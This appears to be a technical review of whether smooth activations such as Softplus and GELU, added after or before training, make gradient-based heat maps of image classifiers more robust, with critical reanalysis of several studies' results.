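One possible repair, which takes little computation, is to run unlabelled pictures through the swapped network and recompute the stored averages. This would recentre every unit without changing the weights, but it would not restore the original slopes, so accuracy might recover only partly.

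The same β can smooth one network mildly and another severely, depending on the size of the units' inputs. Dombrowski and colleagues ran their main experiments on VGG-16, which in its original form has no normalization layers to keep those inputs small. The β of "around one" recommended from those experiments may therefore be far too low for a network with batch normalization.

The shift also affects the explanation-only copy, where it is easier to miss because the copy isn't used for predictions. Anyone using β-smoothing can check for the shift by running the copy as a classifier. If its labels differ from the ReLU network's, its heat maps explain different decisions from the ones the ReLU network made.

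### Curvature Tuning

Accuracy can survive a swap after training if the new activation avoids most of the shift. Hu and Balestriero (2025), in *Curvature Tuning*, replace every ReLU in a trained network with the average of two smooth functions:

f(x) = ½ x σ(tx/(1 − t)) + ½ (1 − t) ln(1 + e^(x/(1 − t)))

The first half is Swish, a smooth curve that lies below ReLU, and the second half is Softplus with steepness 1/(1 − t). The paper calls the parameter β, but this report uses t because the parameter runs from 0 to 1 and isn't the Softplus steepness. As t approaches 1, the function approaches ReLU, and lower values make the bend wider. At t = 0, the Softplus half still has a steepness of 1, so with this formula the whole network does not become linear, although the paper states that it does.

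Hu and Balestriero mix Softplus and Swish because Softplus raises a unit's average output and Swish lowers it. They argue that in very deep networks, either function alone shifts the decision boundary in a way that only retraining can undo. For standard normal inputs and t = 0.9, the two effects nearly cancel. Softplus alone raises the average by 0.0065, while the mixture lowers it by about 0.0006.

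The most direct test of the swap keeps the whole trained network and evaluates it on the kind of data it learned from. For ResNet-18 the results were:

| Dataset | Accuracy with ReLU | Accuracy after the swap | Best t | Softplus steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.59% | 99.59% | 1.00 | ReLU |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.87% | 94.87% | 1.00 | ReLU |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.19% | 76.21% | 0.97 | 33 |
| ImageNet | 69.76% | 69.84% | 0.94 | 17 |

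So the network stays accurate, but the smoothing is slight. On two of the four datasets, the best choice was no smoothing. On the other two, the chosen steepness was far above 1, the value Dombrowski and colleagues recommend for explanations.

The gains are larger when the network is used on a new dataset. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet rose from 86.46% to 92.11% on handwritten Arabic characters, with t = 0.70, a steepness of about 3. In these experiments, Hu and Balestriero replaced the last layer with a new linear classifier fitted to the network's features. The new classifier can correct for a constant offset in the features, so the result does not show that the original network would have kept working at that steepness.

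The search procedure also makes the results look better than they are. Hu and Balestriero tried values of t from 0.5 upwards in steps of 0.01 and kept whichever scored best on the test set. Since the range includes values next to ReLU, the best value could hardly score much worse than the original. The experiments show that some smoothing does no harm, but not how much smoothing a network can tolerate.

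They found that deeper networks did best with less smoothing, which fits the shift account if shifts accumulate from layer to layer. Across nine new datasets, the average t was 0.80 for ResNet-18, 0.93 for ResNet-50 and 0.95 for ResNet-152, or steepnesses of about 5, 14 and 20. They also tested the two halves of the activation, Swish and Softplus, separately. The average relative gain in accuracy on new tasks was 0.23% with Swish, 2.96% with Softplus and 3.46% with the mixture. The mixture did best, as the shift account predicts, but Softplus alone came close, so the shift evidently did not do severe damage at the steepnesses they selected.

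Hu and Balestriero measured the robustness of labels, not of heat maps. Curvature Tuning raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 0.3% to 9.3% under a standard attack that limits the change to each pixel. Gains like this account for the paper's headline improvement of 348%, which is large mainly because the starting value is almost zero. Labels and explanations can differ in robustness, so Curvature Tuning is good evidence that a careful swap can preserve a network's accuracy but only indirect evidence about its explanations. The version that Hu, Gamba and Balestriero presented at NeurIPS 2025 keeps the idea of a single parameter inside the activation function.

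### Attacks on smoothed explanations

Tang and colleagues object that attackers have manipulated explanations even in networks that already use Softplus. In the 2019 attack, for example, Dombrowski and colleagues computed their perturbations on Softplus copies with β between 10 and 100. This is evidence that Softplus alone doesn't protect explanations, but not evidence against using a small β, because a Softplus with β = 100 behaves like ReLU for most practical purposes.

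Mehrpanah and colleagues consider it unclear what activation smoothing would add to vision transformers, which use GELU, another smooth activation, by default.

Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) raise a more serious objection in *On Smoothed Explanations*. They tested several smoothing approaches, some of which smooth the heat map and some the network's decision surface. The explanations these produced were better than the plain gradient in some settings and worse in others. The smoothed explanations resisted mainly additive attacks, which add a small number to each pixel value, but a combination of additive and non-additive attacks could still manipulate them.

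A non-additive attack changes the picture in some other way, such as shifting or warping it slightly. The bounds in the previous section offer little protection against such attacks, because they limit the change in an explanation in proportion to the distance between the pixel values of two inputs, and a warp that looks tiny can produce a large distance. If a picture 224 pixels high has one sharp vertical edge between black and white, moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes 672 values from 0 to 1, a distance of 26. Adding 8 intensity steps out of 255 to every value in the picture gives a distance of only 12.

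The theorems don't cover such distances, so they still hold, but they are not enough for a doctor looking at a scan, who cares whether two pictures look the same. Smoothing defends against small additive changes, and a robustness score measured with additive attacks alone is weak evidence of protection against an opponent who can also warp the picture.

### Smoothing as a tool for the attacker

An attacker who searches for a perturbation on a Softplus copy of the network, as in the 2019 attack, has to compromise on β. For a unit whose input is 0.1 away from the kink, the second derivative is 1.97 at β = 10, which is large enough to reveal the kink, but only 0.0045 at β = 100, which reveals almost nothing. If β is too small, however, the copy's heat maps differ from the original's, so a perturbation that works on the copy may fail on the original network.

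Dombrowski and colleagues got slightly better results by raising β during the attack. At step k of T they used

β(k) = β₀ (β_e/β₀)^(k/T)

with β₀ = 10 and β_e = 100, so β is about 32 halfway through. For DenseNet-121 they had to go from 30 to 300, because at lower values the copy's heat map did not resemble the original.

Anyone measuring robustness has the same problem as the attacker. Mehrpanah and colleagues avoid it by differentiating the negative log-probability −l_i instead of the logit z_i, although the reason they give is consistency with the theory of how networks learn. For the correct class, −l_i is the loss that training usually minimises, so the attribution becomes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The minus sign flips the sign of every value in the map but doesn't change the distance between two maps, so it doesn't change R.

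Changing from logits to log-probabilities does change what the heat map explains. Its formula is

−∇l_i = Σ_j p_j (∇z_j − ∇z_i)

The gradient of class i's logit shows which input changes would raise that class's score. The gradient of its log-probability shows which changes would raise that score relative to the scores of the other classes, each weighted by its probability. If the other classes exchange probabilities, the gradient map can change direction even though the predicted class is as probable as before.

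This can happen in a network with no activation functions. Take three classes with logits z₁ = −x₁ − x₂, z₂ = −x₂ and z₃ = −x₁. At the input (−4.18, −5.28), the probabilities are 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. Swapping the two coordinates swaps the two small probabilities and leaves the first at 0.98. The gradient of z₁ is (−1, −1) at both inputs, so its explanation does not change. The gradient of −l₁ changes from (0.015, 0.005) to (0.005, 0.015), an angle of 53° and a distance of 0.89 between the rescaled maps. No choice of β could reduce that difference, so a value of R measured with log-probabilities shouldn't replace one measured with logits.

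### Does the attack miss the kinks?

Inside each linear region of a ReLU network, an attacker can use the second derivatives of the log-probabilities to change the explanation map by shifting the balance between rival classes, but these derivatives contain no information about the nearest kink. The attack may therefore make the network look more robust than it is.

With two classes, the formula reduces to −∇l₁ = p₂(∇z₂ − ∇z₁). Only p₂ varies within a region, and it changes the length of the map but not its direction. R compares directions, so apart from the penalty for changing the output, its derivative is zero everywhere except at the borders, and the attacker faces the original problem with ReLU.

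Having more classes helps somewhat. Mehrpanah and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Ten classes have nine independent differences between logits, so at any point inside a region the derivatives can steer the attack in at most nine independent directions, out of 150,528 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The attack may still cross kinks by accident, and R records any jump this reveals because the evaluator recomputes the heat map after each step.

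In a Softplus network, the derivatives also include the activation's curvature, which guides the same attack better. A comparison between the two networks would therefore tend to make the ReLU network's explanations look more robust than they are and understate the benefit of smoothing. An evaluator could estimate the size of this bias by attacking the ReLU network a second time through a Softplus copy with rising β. Since R is defined as a maximum, the larger of the two results is the better estimate.

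## What happens when the smoother activation is built in before training?

A network trained with Softplus from the start can adapt to the shift in outputs that damages a network whose activations are swapped after training. If all the outputs feeding a unit are higher by a constant c, the unit's weighted sum rises by c times the sum of its weights, and training can lower the unit's bias by the same amount. Batch normalization also no longer causes a problem, because the averages it stores come from Softplus outputs.

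Training with Softplus also means that the same network is used for the predictions and the heat map. The gradient is exactly that of the deployed classifier, so nobody has to check whether a smoothed copy still agrees with the original.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed training networks with a smoother activation in a 2020 preprint, which appeared in a journal in 2022. They trained a small network with four convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and no normalization layers on CIFAR-10. They compared ReLU with Softplus at β = 10, 5, 1 and 0.5, training each version at five strengths of weight decay. They then added normally distributed noise to the test images and correlated the gradient maps of the original and noisy images.

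The table gives the average correlation when the noise had a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range, with test accuracy in brackets. It omits results for the weakest and strongest non-zero weight decay. At the strongest, even the ReLU network's accuracy fell to 81.4%.

| Activation | No weight decay | Weight decay 0.0005 | Weight decay 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 (85.8%) | 0.45 (88.6%) | 0.62 (86.1%) |
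| β = 10 | 0.34 (85.6%) | 0.49 (88.8%) | 0.64 (86.1%) |
| β = 5 | 0.39 (85.6%) | 0.53 (88.8%) | 0.64 (85.4%) |
| β = 1 | 0.61 (85.6%) | 0.63 (86.8%) | 0.71 (83.4%) |
| β = 0.5 | 0.67 (84.5%) | 0.67 (85.4%) | 0.85 (77.6%) |

In the middle column, which the paper uses for its main result, β = 10 and β = 5 do not reduce accuracy but raise the correlation by only 0.04 and 0.08. The correlation rises most, by 0.10, between β = 5 and β = 1, where accuracy also starts to fall. The loss, which Dombrowski and colleagues call slight, is about 2 percentage points at β = 1 and 3 at β = 0.5.

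The trend held for four other explanation methods, including integrated gradients and LRP. Laplace noise gave similar results, but Softplus helped less against salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a few pixels fully black or white.

These experiments use random perturbations, so they measure average robustness rather than resistance to an attacker, even though the paper calls the noisy images "adversarially perturbed". Each entry also comes from a single trained network, so a difference of 0.02 may be due to chance variation between training runs.

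### Is it the steepness or the weights?

A smaller β and smaller weights both lower the bound on curvature, so a fair test of β has to hold the weights roughly constant. Down the table's column for a weight decay of 0.0005, the average weight norm stays between 10.6 and 11.9 while the correlation rises from 0.45 to 0.67, so smoothing has an effect separate from that of smaller weights. Training could in principle have undone this effect by rescaling the layers, but the pattern of weights is evidence against this. In the trained networks that Dombrowski and colleagues plot, the fifth layer always has the largest norm, whereas rescaling by hand moves the maximum to another layer.

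In the ReLU row, strong weight decay cuts the average norm from 30.8 to 4.8 and raises the correlation from 0.32 to 0.62, with slightly better accuracy than no weight decay. This makes the ReLU network about as robust to this noise as a Softplus network with β = 1 and no weight decay. Anyone who compares a smoothed network with a ReLU network trained without weight decay will therefore overestimate the need for smoothing.

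The two methods differ more when the noise is weak. With noise at 0.5% of the input range, β = 1 without weight decay gives a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.89 for ReLU with strong weight decay. Even β = 10, which barely helps at 2.5%, raises the correlation from 0.73 to 0.81 in networks without weight decay. This fits the two-unit example, where the explanation was stable only against steps much shorter than 1/β. The weaker result for salt-and-pepper noise may have the same cause, since that noise changes the values of individual pixels by large amounts.

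Accuracy is lowest when a small β is combined with strong weight decay, although this combination also gives the most stable maps. At β = 0.5, accuracy falls from 84.5% without weight decay to 77.6% with it. Large weights can push a unit's inputs beyond the curved part of Softplus, so that the unit still switches on and off much as it would with ReLU. Weight decay keeps the weights small, which probably leaves the network too close to linear for the task.

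The average size of the Hessian does not predict these correlations well. With β = 0.5 and no weight decay, the average size is 39 and the correlation at 2.5% noise is 0.67. With β = 5 and strong weight decay, the average size is 7.5, but the correlation is slightly lower, at 0.64. Weight decay shrinks the gradient along with the Hessian, and a correlation is unaffected by the overall size of the gradient, so the correlation should depend on how large the Hessian is relative to the gradient.

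### Centred Softplus with a learnable β

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, measure exactly this ratio, which they call normalized curvature:

C(x) = ‖∇²f(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε)

Here f is the classification loss, ‖∇²f‖ is the largest factor by which the Hessian stretches any vector, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling f doubles both the Hessian and the gradient, so it leaves C almost unchanged. A small perturbation δ changes the gradient by at most about ‖δ‖C(x) times the gradient's length.

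For a single Softplus unit, the ratio of the second derivative to the first is β(1 − σ(βx)), which never exceeds β. Lowering β therefore lowers the unit's normalized curvature too, but Srinivas and colleagues point out that Softplus behaves badly when β is small. Its output at zero is ln(2)/β, which grows without limit as β approaches zero. Stacking layers makes this worse, because a unit that receives ln(k)/β returns ln(k + 1)/β. Starting from zero, n applications give ln(n + 1)/β. For 17 applications, that is 2.9 at β = 1 and 29 at β = 0.1.

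Their remedy is to subtract the value at zero:

s₀(x) = s(x) − ln(2)/β = (1/β) ln((1 + e^(βx))/2)

This centred Softplus returns zero at zero, even when applied repeatedly. It still approaches ReLU as β goes to infinity, and as β goes to zero it approaches the line x/2 instead of diverging.

Subtracting a constant does not change any slope, so at a given β the centred version is as curved as the ordinary one. In a fully connected network, the next layer's biases could subtract the same constant. Centring gives training a sensible starting point and keeps it stable if β becomes very small.

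Centring Softplus would not have made the swap after training work. With standard normal inputs and β = 1, replacing ReLU with ordinary Softplus raises a unit's average output by 0.41, while replacing it with centred Softplus lowers it by 0.29. At β = 10, centring makes the change in average output about ten times larger, because ordinary Softplus's average is already very close to ReLU's.

Srinivas and colleagues also let the network learn a separate β for each activation layer. Training could otherwise produce activations with sharp bends, so they add the sum of the β values, multiplied by a small constant, to the training loss. Their full design also limits how much the layers between the activations can amplify a signal, by rescaling the weights and capping the scaling in batch normalization.

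The networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. The "standard" network used the Softplus activation with β = 1,000, which is almost ReLU but has a second derivative everywhere.

| Network | Average gradient length | Average normalized curvature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 1,000 | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% |
| Ordinary Softplus with weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 77.4% |
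| Centred Softplus with penalized β | 17.0 | 57 | 77.3% |
| Full design | 22.0 | 70 | 77.3% |

Ordinary Softplus alone achieves most of the reduction in curvature. The paper reports the same weight decay for all its models, so the difference between the first two rows most likely comes from β. The full design did no better than ordinary Softplus and slightly worse than the centred activation alone. Srinivas and colleagues still advise restraining every part of the network, because unrestrained layers might compensate in other architectures. With the full design, curvature also fell by factors of 1.8 to 3.1 in three other combinations of network and dataset, and accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point in either direction.

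Accuracy was unchanged partly because Srinivas and colleagues searched over penalty strengths and kept the largest that did not harm performance. This is a sensible way to build a classifier, but the table therefore shows only how much they could smooth the network without reducing accuracy, not how far accuracy would fall with further smoothing.

To test the gradients themselves, they added random noise of total length 0.001 to 0.1 and measured how far the gradient moved relative to its length. They report that low-curvature networks improved on the standard one by an order of magnitude, closely following the predicted trend. In their summary, they attribute this improvement to the full design combined with a penalty on the gradient's length, a combination that reduced normalized curvature to 25. The full design alone reduced curvature by a factor of about four, so the approximation predicts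 a fourfold improvement, with the gradient changing by about 7% instead of 27% at a noise length of 0.001.

The noise in this test is very weak. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the weakest noise in Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments has a length of about 0.28 on a CIFAR image, nearly three times that of the strongest noise here. The tenfold improvement therefore applies to tiny perturbations, where smoothing should work best.

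Smoothing barely made the predicted labels more robust. Under an attack of length 0.1, accuracy was 37.6% for the standard network, 38.0% for ordinary Softplus and 39.7% for the full design. When the network's output has a steep but even slope, the heat map stays stable, but a small change to the input can still change the label.

### When someone attacks the ranking

Both groups tested random noise, whereas Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested deliberate attacks in *Robust Ranking Explanations*. They trained a Softplus network as one of several baselines for their own method and attacked all of them. Their datasets include three tables of personal records (Adult, Bank and COMPAS), two image collections, and two sets of brain networks (ADHD and BP).

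The table shows the percentage of the k most important features that are still among the top k after an attack. Here k is 8 for the tabular datasets and 50 or more for the others. The ranking attack looks for a perturbation that narrows the gaps between the top k features and all the others without changing the predicted class.

| Dataset | ReLU | ReLU with weight decay | Softplus |
|---|---|---|---|
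| Adult | 87.6 | 91.7 | 97.4 |
| Bank | 83.0 | 82.4 | 95.4 |
| COMPAS | 84.2 | 87.7 | 99.5 |
| MNIST (digits) | 59.0 | 59.1 | 62.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 64.2 | 67.2 |
| ADHD | 45.5 | 47.6 | 42.5 |
| BP | 69.4 | 69.4 | 68.7 |

Softplus helped a lot on the tabular datasets. It was the best of the study's eleven methods on COMPAS and came within 0.1 points of the best on Adult. The gain was small on images, and Softplus did slightly worse than ReLU on brain networks. A second attack, which maximizes the overall distance between the two heat maps, gave smaller differences on most datasets, partly because it displaced fewer top features.

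High scores are easier to reach on the tabular datasets because they have few features. Adult has 28, Bank 18 and COMPAS 16, according to *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022), a longer account of the same experiments. Two random rankings of 16 features would share half of their top 8 on average. Even so, on COMPAS the attack displaced about 16% of the top features with ReLU and only 0.5% with Softplus.

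Two things could explain the weak results on images. The top 50 of 3,072 values are probably close together, so a small change in the gradient can reorder them even if the map as a whole looks much the same. The attacker also had a larger budget on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation of total length 5 compared with 1 on the tabular data. A perturbation that large may push many units across the bends in their activation functions.

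Chen and colleagues conclude that methods that only smooth the curvature are unstable across datasets and usually perform badly. "Unstable" is a fair description of Softplus, but it did not perform badly on tabular data. The study does show that the large gains under weak noise cannot be used to predict what happens when an attacker targets the top pixels of an image.

### What it costs

Building in the smoother activation requires a new training run. In the experiments of Srinivas and colleagues, on a single consumer graphics card, each pass through the training data took about 100 seconds for ordinary Softplus with weight decay and 160 for the full design. Over the 200 passes they used, that is about five and a half hours for the former and nearly nine for the latter. The extra time comes mainly from rescaling the weights, which their tests suggest is unnecessary for ResNet-18. Their standard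 network also uses Softplus, so these timings do not show whether its logarithm and exponential are slower than ReLU's simple comparison.

Swapping the activation after training takes far less computation than training a large network. Hu and Balestriero need only forward passes through the finished network for each candidate setting.

Retraining also produces a different network. Even if its overall accuracy is the same, it will classify some inputs differently, so a hospital would have to validate it again before using it. Its heat maps also cannot explain decisions that the old network has already made, so training with Softplus is not an option for auditing a model in use.

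β is also hard to choose. The best value depends on weight decay, as the CIFAR-10 table shows, and each combination of the two needs its own training run. Making β learnable still requires choosing how strongly to penalize it. The published values are hard to carry over to another architecture because the units' inputs may differ in size.

The initial random weights may need adjusting too. The usual scheme for ReLU gives each weight a variance of 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. ReLU halves the mean square of a standard normal signal, and the factor of 2 restores it. Softplus at β = 1 reduces the mean square only to 0.92, so the next layer's inputs start with a mean square of 1.84 instead of 1. Much of that comes from the constant offset, which carries no information about the picture. Centred Softplus reduces the mean square to 0.28, so the next layer's inputs start at only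 0.57.

Such errors accumulate over many layers, although batch normalization corrects them at each step. A shallow network can evidently tolerate these errors without normalization, since the six-layer network of Dombrowski and colleagues still reached about 85% accuracy at β = 0.5. A deep network without normalization would be a harder case, so it makes sense to choose the variance of its initial weights to suit the activation.

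A compromise that needs less compute would be to swap the activation in a finished network and then train it for a few more passes, so that the biases and stored averages can adjust. Chen and colleagues tried short retraining, of at most 10 passes, with several other defences, but left out Softplus because it changes the model's structure.

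## Does retraining make explanations more robust than the swap alone?

Retraining did not make explanations more robust than the swap alone in a study that Mehrpanah and colleagues presented at ICML 2026. Under attack, the heat maps of their retrained ResNet-50 changed slightly more than those of the swapped one. But the retrained network still classified 75% of photos correctly, while the swapped network did no better than guessing.

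### The networks and their training

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a base network with ReLU, made the post-hoc version from it, and trained the ante-hoc version from scratch. The main experiments used ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on Imagenette at 224 by 224 pixels. The researchers also trained smaller networks of both types on CIFAR-10 and STL-10.

Every convolutional network in the comparison used Softplus with β = 1. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and uses attention layers to pass information between them. Its usual activation, GELU, multiplies the input x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Because GELU is already smooth, Mehrpanah and colleagues gave the base transformer ReLU instead and used GELU for the other two versions.

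The change in activation is milder in the transformers. GELU's second derivative peaks at 0.80, the same as that of a Softplus with β = 3.2. For standard normal inputs, replacing ReLU with GELU lowers a unit's average output by 0.12, while replacing it with a Softplus with β = 1 raises it by 0.41. The transformers' normalization layers also compute new averages for each image instead of using stored ones, which removes part of any offset.

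Training otherwise followed an ordinary recipe of stochastic gradient descent without weight decay, on photos that were randomly cropped, flipped and blended in pairs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was 0.005 for the three ResNet-50 versions and 0.001 for the three ViT-B/16 versions.

Networks with different activations learn at different speeds, so researchers have to decide when to stop training each one. In their 2025 study, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that ReLU networks usually converge faster than smooth ones, and they stopped training at a fixed validation accuracy (the accuracy on photos kept out of training). In 2026 they stopped at a fixed training loss instead. They argue that matching accuracy makes little sense when learning rates differ, because the learning rate affects accuracy. They also argue that matching the test loss is infeasible for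 a network that is changed only after training.

Stopping at the same training loss is a reasonable way to compare the base and retrained networks, but the swapped network's loss changes after the swap, so it no longer matches. Raising β brings the swapped network closer to the base network, so it would be fairer to raise β until the swapped network is as accurate as the retrained one, and then compare their values of R. The objection about learning rates doesn't apply, since both versions used the same rate.

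The choice of β = 1 for the swap is also odd because Mehrpanah and colleagues say they searched over each method's settings and gave priority to validation accuracy. For the swap, this would favour a large β, which keeps the network close to the original. Presumably the 2026 study used β = 1 for both routes to keep the amount of smoothing equal.

### Accuracy and sensitivity on Imagenette

| Version | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 R | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 R |
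|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (ReLU) | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Ante-hoc (retrained) | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Post-hoc (swapped) | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

Imagenette has ten classes of similar size, so random guessing would be about 10% accurate. A program that labelled every photo "parachute" would be about as accurate, and its explanations would be perfectly stable because its output never depends on the photo. The swapped ResNet-50's perfect robustness score therefore has no practical value. Mehrpanah and colleagues likewise warn against relying on a robustness score alone.

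The 2019 proposal by Dombrowski and colleagues uses the smoothed copy only for the heat maps, so the 10% figure is also not a fair measure of that proposal. The predictions would have kept their 77% accuracy, but the heat maps would have come from a copy that cannot distinguish the classes.

For the ResNet-50, retraining cut the angle between the original and attacked heat maps from about 35° in the base network to about 6°. Accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points, less than the reported spreads of 3 and 5 points.

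ViT-B/16 is the only setting with published accuracies in which both the swap and retraining produced a working classifier. The retrained model was 4 percentage points more accurate than the swapped one, and its R was higher by 0.01, or less than one degree. The swapped transformer was significantly more robust by the study's test, but a difference this small would hardly matter to anyone reading the maps. Both versions were less accurate than the base transformer. The retrained model's lower accuracy is surprising because GELU is the standard choice for this architecture. The fixed learning rate or the stopping rule may have suited ReLU better.

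R also varies a lot between photos, which the averages don't show. For the retrained ResNet-50, R was 0.10 with a spread of 0.21, and R can hardly go below zero, so the distribution must be lopsided. For example, an R of zero for 81% of the photos and 0.54 for the other 19% would fit these figures. A heat map with an R of 0.54 has turned by about 31°. A doctor would want to know how common such cases are, which can't be worked out from the average.

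With 500 photos per setting, the random choice of photos can't explain the main result. If the spreads are standard deviations across photos, the difference of 0.51 between the base and retrained ResNet-50 has a standard error of about 0.03. But this standard error doesn't account for differences between training runs. Another run with different random starting weights could produce a different average R, and testing more photos would not reveal that.

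Mehrpanah and colleagues also rank the methods overall by adding up each one's ranks for accuracy, sensitivity, computation and the number of settings to tune. The swap and retraining tie, and both rank above the base network. This ranking is not a good guide to which method to use, because a ResNet-50 with chance-level accuracy can tie with one at 75%. The swap and retraining also rank the same on computation, although the swap needs no retraining.

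### Other attributions and random perturbations

The study repeated the comparison with five other attributions. One of them is DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's output with its output on a reference picture and divides the difference among the inputs. It also replaced the attack with random perturbations. For ResNet-50 on Imagenette, the average values of R were:

| Attribution | Base, attack | Retrained, attack | Swapped, attack | Base, random | Retrained, random | Swapped, random |
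|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

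Under attack, retraining lowered R for every attribution except guided backpropagation, and the swap reduced all of them to zero. The differences were much smaller under random perturbations. For the plain gradient, R was 0.23 for the base network, 0.15 after retraining and 0.13 after the swap. The swapped network did worse than the retrained one with integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, so its advantage isn't consistent, even leaving aside its accuracy. For ViT-B/16 under random perturbations, the plain gradient's R was 0.05 for the base network and 0.01 for both smoothed versions.

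The guided backpropagation row probably adds no independent evidence about the smoothed networks. For eleven of the twelve smoothed networks across all the datasets, the attack results for guided backpropagation have exactly the same mean and spread as those for the plain gradient. This is likely because common software for guided backpropagation changes the backward pass only at ReLU units, so it returns the plain gradient in a network without them.

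### How strong was the attack?

Several of these numbers are hard to reconcile. R is the largest change within a given radius, so a random perturbation inside that radius shouldn't change the map more than the attack does. But random perturbations changed the base network's gradient × input map by 0.25, while the attack changed it by only 0.12. For the swapped network's plain gradient, the values were 0.13 and 0.00. Either the random perturbations were larger than those the attack could use, or the attack fell well short of the maximum.

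Mehrpanah and colleagues used 10 steps of size 0.01 within a radius of 1, and held the length of the input vector fixed throughout. How far such an attack can go depends on what the 0.01 refers to:

- If every step has length 0.01, ten steps cover at most 0.1, a tenth of the permitted radius.
- If every pixel value moves by 0.01, a single step has length 3.9, and the attack reaches the edge of the radius at once.
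- If the step is 0.01 times the derivative that guides the attack, a flatter network also produces shorter steps. R then falls faster than the network's curvature does.

The first and third cases would both make the smoothed networks look more robust than they are. Smoothing works best against steps much shorter than 1/β, which is 1 here, and a short attack takes only such steps. This would fit the plain-gradient results, where retraining cut R by a factor of 6 under attack but only 1.5 under random perturbations.

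For attention-based explanations, which often gave smaller values, the same study used 50 steps of size 0.05. A similar increase for the gradient maps would be an easy check. Until someone does it, the retrained ResNet-50's R of 0.10 and the swapped network's 0.00 are best read as lower bounds on how far an attacker could change their heat maps, even though the 0.00 looks more definite.

### Smaller datasets

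The plain gradient's results on the two smaller datasets depend heavily on the architecture. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training photos, each 96 by 96 pixels.

| Dataset | Network | Base R | Retrained R | Swapped R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-Tiny | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| STL-10 | ResNet-34 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| STL-10 | ViT-Tiny | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

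The swap and retraining both made the convolutional networks' explanations more robust, and the swap again had the lowest R. Neither helped the small transformers. On STL-10, the swap made the transformer's maps less stable, and variation between photos can't easily explain a difference that large. Mehrpanah and colleagues note that transformers need a lot of data and don't converge reliably on a dataset this small.

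Another reason may be that the activation accounts for less of a transformer's curvature. An attention layer multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and passes them through a softmax, so it adds curvature even if every activation is linear. Replacing ReLU with GELU doesn't change this source of curvature. This can't be the whole reason, because the same replacement did lower R in the larger transformer on Imagenette.

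Mehrpanah and colleagues report no accuracy for the retrained or swapped networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a serious omission given that the ResNet-50 had fallen to chance accuracy. The swapped ResNet-18 is particularly suspicious because, much like that ResNet-50, it has a very low average R (at most 0.03 for all six attributions) and very small spreads. The swapped ResNet-34 may have kept working, since its R is almost the same as the retrained network's, but without an accuracy figure the result can't count as evidence for the swap.

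### Varying β and the learning rate

Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on Imagenette at a range of learning rates, up to the point where training broke down, and compared retraining with the swap at several values of β. They conclude that retraining to improve the network's performance does not consistently make its explanations more robust.

This conclusion may not hold at other learning rates, because the two routes were compared only at 0.005. The learning rate itself strongly affected R. Higher rates lowered it, although the very highest raised it again. The sweep also reports R without accuracy. The swapped network must classify well again at some values between β = 1 and ReLU, and a comparison with retraining would be most useful there, but the published results don't show which values these are. Hu and Balestriero's experiments with a different smooth activation suggest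 looking at a steepness of around 10 or more for a ResNet-50.

At β = 7, robustness got worse. Mehrpanah and colleagues call this interesting and leave the cause to future work.

### Why might retraining not lower sensitivity further?

The study doesn't settle this, so the reasons below are conjectures. The simplest is that the swapped ResNet-50 was stable because it could no longer classify images. To separate ten classes, a network has to respond differently to different pictures, and its gradient usually has to change between them. A network that has lost this ability can be almost linear, with a gradient that barely changes. If so, the retrained network has a higher R partly because it can classify images.

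Retraining may also enlarge the weights, which would restore some of the curvature that the smoother activation removes. A swap doesn't change the weights, but they can grow during retraining, and the 2026 study used no weight decay to limit that growth.

The chain rule shows where the weights come in. For a chain of functions f₁ to f_L that each take one number, the normalized curvature of the whole chain is

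f″/f′ = Σ_i (f_i″/f_i′) × f₁′ f₂′ ⋯ f_(i−1)′

A network's curvature depends on each layer's curvature multiplied by the slopes of the earlier layers, so a network that amplifies its signals more is more curved at the same β. Srinivas and colleagues prove a similar bound for layers with many inputs.

Batch normalization is a likely source of this extra amplification. After a swap, it still uses the statistics stored from the ReLU network, which leaves the signals weaker than before. During retraining, it divides the signals by their new, smaller spread, which restores their strength. Srinivas and colleagues found that networks tended to diverge or fail to train when they limited batch normalization to a slope of 1, so a working network may need some amplification that a swapped one has lost.

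ResNet-50 is an awkward choice for isolating the effect of an activation because it has batch normalization and skip connections. Mehrpanah and colleagues left both out of their 2025 study because they could confound the results.

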